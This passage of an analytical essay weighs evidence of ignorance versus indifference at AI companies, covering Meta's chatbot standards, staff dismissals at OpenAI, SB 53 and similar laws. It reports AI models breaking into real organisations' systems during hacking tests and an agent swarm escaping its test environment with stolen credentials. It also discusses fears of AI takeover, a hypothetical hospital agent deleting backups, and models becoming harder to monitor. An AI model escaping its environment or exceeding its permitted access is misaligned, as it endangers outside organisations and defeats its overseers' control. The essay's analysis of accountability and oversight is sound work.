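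A company's knowledge of a danger can also build up over several warnings. The Next Web mentions another lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of ignoring three warnings about one dangerous user, including its own internal flag for mass casualties. Three warnings about the same person are much harder to overlook than one, if they reached the same team.

### What Meta's staff approved in writing

In each of these disputes, OpenAI can say that nobody approved the harmful behaviour itself, but Meta has more trouble saying this about its chatbots. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards permitted chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta's legal, public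 policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, and so had its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the examples in question after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. According to the document, its standards did not necessarily describe ideal behaviour.

The "erroneous" passage looked deliberate. It came with sample answers and prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Whoever wrote it had thought about sexual content and children and had decided where to draw the line, so ignorance is not a plausible explanation for that person. The managers who approved it may have been ignorant of the passage, because busy managers do sign very long documents without reading every page, and a signature on page 200 is weak evidence that the signer noticed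 page 60.

The document's edit history would show who added the passage and whether any reviewer commented on it. If a reviewer objected and someone kept the passage anyway, Meta would be in much the same position as Ford when it overrode its engineers about the Bronco's roof. Deleting a few lines takes little effort, and Meta did it within days of a reporter's questions. The only apparent reason to have kept them is that a stricter chatbot might have been less engaging, and it is hard to see how a fair decision could have given that reason much weight where children were involved.

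In January 2026, Reuters reported on documents that New Mexico had filed in its case against Meta. They show that the company's child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to companion chatbots capable of romantic role-play involving minors. According to an employee's message, Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the feature. Meta replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively, and that others show Zuckerberg wanting to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Both accounts may be true, since he could have wanted to block those conversations and still rejected a control that would have let parents turn the feature off.

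The same month, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a version with parental controls. The decision came five months after the Reuters story and shortly before the New Mexico trial, so it isn't good evidence of what Meta would have done without either.

### Models that entered real companies' systems

Other records come from AI companies' own disclosures of incidents in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and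 had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to the *Indian Express*.

None of the companies seems to have wanted this, and telling a model that it is in a simulation only makes sense if the testers believe it. Ignorance is the natural explanation for a first incident. But the ignorance may be culpable, because professional security testers know that an attack tool will attack whatever it can reach. Before starting, a tester can take a few minutes to check whether the test environment can reach an outside address.

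A second incident looks much worse only if somebody already knew about the first. Suppose a company runs faulty tests in February, March and May, and first notices in June what its model did. Its main failing was that it did not read its logs, since nobody knew about the first incident when they ran the third test. If an engineer had noticed the February incident in early March, the May test would look much worse, because the managers would have run it knowing that their safeguard could fail.

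This difference can be hard to see from disclosure dates. A company that makes four announcements in six weeks might have kept making the same mistake after a warning, or it might have found a single problem, searched its old records and published everything that turned up. The second company has behaved rather well, but the headlines look the same. For each incident, an investigator needs to know when the test took place, when an employee understood what had happened, and when the people running other tests heard about it.

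Anthropic's first disclosure, on 30 July, warned every competitor that a test environment might be open to the internet without the testers realising. If Meta's and Google's models got out before that date, the two companies can say that no rival had yet published such a case, though they would still have to explain why they did not check their own networks. That excuse is much weaker for any test after 30 July. The incidents may have happened before the news reports of August and September, since a company can confirm in September something that its model did in the spring.

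A company might still argue, as the supervisors at the Iowa quarry did, that it did not know about the particular fault, such as one wrong setting on one machine. That argument is reasonable the first time. Once its staff know that such a setting can be wrong, they should see the need to test the connection before every run, even if they do not know which setting might be wrong. If they skip the test and a model gets out again, they had foreseen the danger in enough detail to prevent it.

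## Evidence that would separate the two explanations at an AI company

The leaders of the main AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of their product, unlike tobacco executives, who spent decades denying the dangers of theirs. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so none of them can now claim that he never considered that AI might do enormous harm.

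The warnings have since become more specific. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, and he urged every leading AI company to act as if the incident had happened to them.

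A general warning doesn't show that somebody foresaw every particular harm. A person who fears that AI will escape human control may never have thought about what a chatbot says to a lonely teenager, so the 2023 statement is almost useless as evidence in a case like Adam Raine's. Amodei's essay is much more useful because it names an incident, a mechanism and a period. If a swarm of Anthropic's agents attacks outside systems in 2027, the company will not be able to claim that nobody there foresaw it.

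### Warning of a catastrophe and carrying on

Critics of the AI companies often argue from these warnings to indifference. The argument can be set out as follows.

Premise 1: The leaders of an AI company believe that its work might contribute to a catastrophe.

Premise 2: They continue the work.

Premise 3: People who continue work that they believe might contribute to a catastrophe give little or no weight to those it would harm.

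Conclusion: The leaders are indifferent.

The second premise is plainly true. Even Amodei's proposal to slow down would not stop the training of new models, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast".

Some people doubt that AI companies believe their own warnings, because a warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower progress. If the warnings were only marketing, the companies would be doing the reverse of what the tobacco industry did, announcing a danger they did not believe in. An investigator can test this by looking at decisions the public was never meant to see, such as how much a company spends to guard against the dangers it describes.

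The third premise is the weakest. It fails if the leaders believe that stopping would leave the danger just as large because rivals would take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the risk that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

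Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company stays in the race and 12 per cent if it leaves. Somebody who cared about the victims would stay. But a strong competitor also makes its rivals hurry. If that pressure adds three percentage points, the chance if the company stays is 13 per cent, and it ought to leave. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people making the estimate will become much richer if it favours staying.

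In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company could set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes would work to some extent. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low for others to copy. Another problem is that every company can give the same reply. If five companies each stay in the race because each thinks it is more careful than the other four, at most one of them is right. But the rest may be honestly mistaken, and a self-serving estimate of a risk is still different from not caring about it.

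### Conduct that would show the reply is sincere

A company can cite its rivals to excuse only what competition requires. Competition might justify training the next model, but not skipping a quick check of a test environment's internet connection. A company that skips such checks and says it must stay ahead is blaming competition for a failure that has another cause.

A company that would slow down if its rivals did should also want a rule that binds all of them, and should ask lawmakers for one in private as well as in public. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already under discussion and argued that it might make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop.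 A month later Amodei published an essay outlining stronger rules, including mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm or stopping states from passing stricter laws. The draft may have been an attempt to write something Congress would pass, and the essay may have been a response to criticism of the draft. Notes from Anthropic's meetings with lawmakers would help show which version it was really pushing for.

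Letting outsiders check is also good evidence, because it makes later lies harder. In September Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, whether or not its competitors did, and by November it had begun working with some. Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead several times for its mission. Investigators could check each case by asking what the company gave up and whether it had a choice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that events have sometimes left it no choice.

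The best evidence would be a condition for stopping that a company announced in advance and then kept. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models. According to *Time*, Anthropic promised in its new policy to delay if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By September, Karpf was describing Anthropic as the leader and Amodei was warning of catastrophic damage within a year. An investigator should therefore ask whether Anthropic's leaders formally considered a delay that autumn, and what they decided.

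### What each explanation predicts

Public warnings are only a starting point, since most disputes will be about a particular product and decision. The table compares what an investigator should expect to find under each explanation.

| Observation | If managers were ignorant | If managers were indifferent | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the release | The people who signed had not received the worrying results | Somebody who had the results signed without asking about them | A signature doesn't show that the signer read the report |
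| Shorter testing | Nobody expected the missing tests to find anything | Managers cut tests that had begun to find problems | Automation can make short tests as good as long ones |
| A safety framework changed just before a model would breach it | Drafting began before anyone had tested the model | Drafting began when the model's results came in | The same results may show that the old rule was badly written |
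| A study stopped | Managers ended it before seeing any results | Managers ended it after a bad result and did not replace it | The method may have been poor |
| A cheap fix declined | Managers did not know about the problem it would solve | They knew, and preferred to keep users or a launch date | The fix may have had other costs, or may not have worked |
| Response after learning | Prompt, even if costly and if no outsider knows yet | Slow until a journalist or regulator asks | Withdrawing software can cost very little |
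| Treatment of staff who object | Managers look into the objection, even if they reject it | Managers punish the objector and ignore the objection | People who object can also break rules |

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users. The missing evidence is a list of the people who approved the release and the documents each had received.

The *Financial Times* reported the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from several months to a few days. The company answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could well be right, but a person who had tested an earlier model, GPT-4, told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. A manager who knew this had reason to expect that a few days might not be enough. If the manager didn't know, the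 cut looks more like ignorance.

The row on safety frameworks needs more care, because a company that rewrites a rule knows about the rule. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security requirements for its next tier of models, so that it no longer had to protect a model against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process it. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that tier. Anthropic published the change and may have had good reasons to think such a theft unlikely, though the timing looks bad. To tell fair weighing from indifference, we would need to know whether anybody estimated the risk from employees before the change, and whether they did so before the company chose the release date.

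In April 2025, OpenAI added to its framework that it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Announcing this in advance is more candid than doing it quietly later. It also gives outsiders something to check, because OpenAI should be able to name the rival's system if it ever uses the exception.

Good examples of stopped studies at AI companies are hard to find. The best-documented case in the industry is still Meta's Project Mercury, which concerned Facebook. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that people close to OpenAI's economic research claimed the company had become reluctant to publish bad news about AI and jobs. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. When a company withholds a study instead of stopping it, its managers still learn what it found, so they have a weaker claim to ignorance, though the public loses about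 as much.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrates the rows on easy fixes and on speed. Around the start of 2026, people were using it on the social network X to remove the clothing from photographs of women and, in some cases, children. On 9 January X restricted the image tool to paying subscribers. About five days later, it announced that it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Musk wrote on 14 January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made. By then regulators in several countries had been complaining for days, often about images that did not show full nudity, so his statement leaves open what he did know. The first restriction also suggests indifference, because managers who had just discovered an abuse would normally want to stop it for everyone, and that turned out to be feasible within the week.

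### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A 2026 dispute at OpenAI bears on how companies treat staff who object. In January the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

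The other dispute concerns three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whose dismissal became public on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

When OpenAI fired three safety researchers, it called the matter a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not describe the violations or link the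 dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

The researchers gave their side in posts on X and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Each gives a different reason.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job.

Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

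Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

All three deny leaking information to a news site that had written about one of OpenAI's models, and say the article damaged their work.

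Much of this would be easy to check. Wang's request to the IT department and her message to the executive should both have dates. Korbak's case depends on what the rules were in August. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes them as "being developed in real time" during the investigation. A dated copy of the policy would show which account is right. OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence either way, because employers seldom discuss dismissals.

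Both accounts could also be partly true. Employees who work closely with outsiders will sometimes share more than they should, and a company that dislikes their work may decide to enforce rules it usually ignores. An investigator could look at what happened to staff who shared sensitive information with a customer or an investor. If those staff got a warning while the safety researchers lost their jobs, the researchers' account becomes much more plausible.

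Proof of retaliation would show that somebody at OpenAI wanted to control what outsiders learned, perhaps out of fear of a lawsuit, but not that the company was indifferent to the harm. How the company treats the work after the dismissals is more revealing. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access, although Altman had promised on 12 September to let independent evaluators in on much the same terms as employees. If the work stops, the company probably objected at least partly to the safety work itself, but if METR keeps its access and others take over the monitoring, the objection to these three people was probably personal or procedural.

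The dismissals could also make OpenAI's managers more ignorant. The researchers report that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the managers will hear about fewer dangers, and their ignorance will be real but partly their own fault.

### An invented incident

Suppose an AI company sells an agent that maintains hospitals' computer networks. The agent deletes a hospital's backup files to free space. The main system then fails, and two patients die after getting the wrong drugs. An investigator wants to know whether the vice-president who approved the release was ignorant of the danger or indifferent to it. Most such accidents come from oversights, so she starts with a 25 per cent probability of indifference.

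She then finds five pieces of evidence. All the chances in the table are invented, and each takes account of the evidence above it.

| Evidence | Chance if indifferent | Chance if ignorant | Likelihood ratio | Probability of indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cut testing from six weeks to two | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 33% |
| The vice-president opened a test report in which the agent deleted backups in three of 200 trials | 40% | 5% | 8 | 80% |
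| A tester had emailed him about the same three trials | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 86% |
| He put off a two-day fix that would make the agent ask before deleting anything | 30% | 10% | 3 | 95% |
| He switched off deletion for every customer within six hours, before any outsider knew of the deaths | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 86% |

The email gets a ratio of only 1.5 because it repeats what was in the report, though it does make it less likely that he overlooked the three trials. An investigator who treated it as separate evidence, with a ratio of 8 like the report's, would count one test result twice and finish at 97 per cent instead of 86.

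Pieces of evidence can also be linked by a shared cause, even when one document doesn't repeat another. A fixed launch date might explain the shorter tests, the report that the manager opened but did not take in, and the postponed fix. A manager in a hurry does all of these things, whether or not he cares about patients. If the investigator learns that the whole company was working towards one date, she might lower the ratio for the postponed fix from 3 to 1.5, which would bring the final figure down to 75 per cent.

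The vice-president's reason for putting off the fix might show whether he was indifferent or weighed the risk fairly, whereas opening the report and receiving the email are consistent with both. If he asked how the files had come back in the three trials, and learned that hospitals normally keep a second copy elsewhere, he made a judgment that turned out badly. If he wrote only that customers dislike extra prompts, he probably did not think about the patients.

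### Records that the law now secures

Most of these documents exist only if somebody chose to write them and nobody deleted them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest AI companies keep some of them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law therefore secures part of the evidence for one row of the table, but it doesn't make the company reveal the most useful part, which is when it first saw the results of the model it was about to release.

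The law also requires a way for some safety staff to anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. This could matter a great deal for punitive damages, which in California depend on the state of mind of senior people. A director who has received a warning in a quarterly report will find it harder to deny knowing about it.

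A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a case can still depend on the company's state of mind when it made the statement. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

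The definitions leave out most of the harm that people have sued AI companies over. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Adam Raine's death and the Tumbler Ridge shooting both fall far below those thresholds. The Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable either, since it injured nobody and did little damage. The incident reports and staff warnings are also exempt from California's public records law, so a victim's family would have to get them through a lawsuit.

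*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies further gaps. The law protects neither outside evaluators nor the contractors that AI companies often use to test models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. An employee can also sue. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. That would force the company to give its reasons. But the law protects only reports to public authorities, managers and certain colleagues, so it is doubtful whether it covers what Korbak told METR.

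New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frameworks and incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can fine a company, including for misleading answers, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to companies that act "intentionally or negligently", so the Commission can punish a company without deciding which it was. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a test.

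*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress. Only the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would also require companies to report incidents, according to its sponsors' press release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But it is not yet law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

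For now, evaluators and auditors depend mainly on promises. In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and board reviews are due to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

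An evaluator who sits in on meetings could record what managers heard before an accident. Investigators almost never have such a record from someone who did not work for those managers. Managers might respond by holding the important conversations elsewhere, as Google's employees did when they learned to discuss sensitive topics without leaving a record. None of the California provisions described here requires a company to keep the drafts, chats and objections behind a release decision. Requiring companies to preserve these for every major release, along with a list of who approved it, would cost little and would help in nearly every row of the table.

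### A warning in a log that nobody reads

All these records depend on a person having noticed the danger, but AI companies increasingly use AI systems to look for it. Suppose the company in the hospital case has a model read a million customer conversations every night and note anything unusual. In April the model flags that the network agent has deleted backups at nine organisations, that some of the agent's users are hospitals, and that patients could die. The note goes into a log with 4,000 others, and no employee opens it until after the deaths.

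A company is ordinarily treated as knowing what its employees know, but a model is not an employee, so this rule suggests that the company did not know. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of the law on agents treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Singapore's highest court took a similar approach in 2020, in a dispute over trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the going rate. To decide whether one side knew that the other was making a mistake, the judges looked at what that side's programmer had known. This worked because the program only followed rules he had written, but nobody wrote the warning about hospitals in advance.

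Diamantis's test supports the opposite conclusion, since sending the note to a person would have taken almost no effort. But a model that can read every complaint and test report in an afternoon makes nearly any inference easy, and once most companies use one, nearly any inference is also obvious by industry standards. Under the test, a company could then count as knowing almost everything that follows from its files, which is the result Diamantis wanted to avoid.

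The share of false alarms matters here too, as it did with the charger engineers' 2,000 warnings. Leaving the log unread proves little about the managers if only four of the 4,000 notes are correct, but is very hard to excuse if half are.

Only people can be indifferent, whatever the courts decide about the company's knowledge, so investigators should look at who decided what would happen to the notes. An engineer who built the log without thinking about who would read it was careless. A manager who received an alert for each serious note, and turned off the alerts about injuries but kept those about unpaid bills, chose whose losses mattered. Managers who read only an AI-written summary that leaves out the danger may not know about it, but somebody wrote the instructions for the summary, and those should be on file.

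Investigators and safety teams can often follow a model's reasoning because the model writes it out, but Korbak and colleagues warn that leading models are becoming harder to monitor. They want companies to avoid designs that make this worse. A model that reasons without writing anything down could take account of a danger and leave no record of it. If a company adopts such a design because it is faster, its managers are also deciding how much they will be able to find out later, much as Philip Morris's managers did when they closed the laboratory that had studied nicotine in rats.
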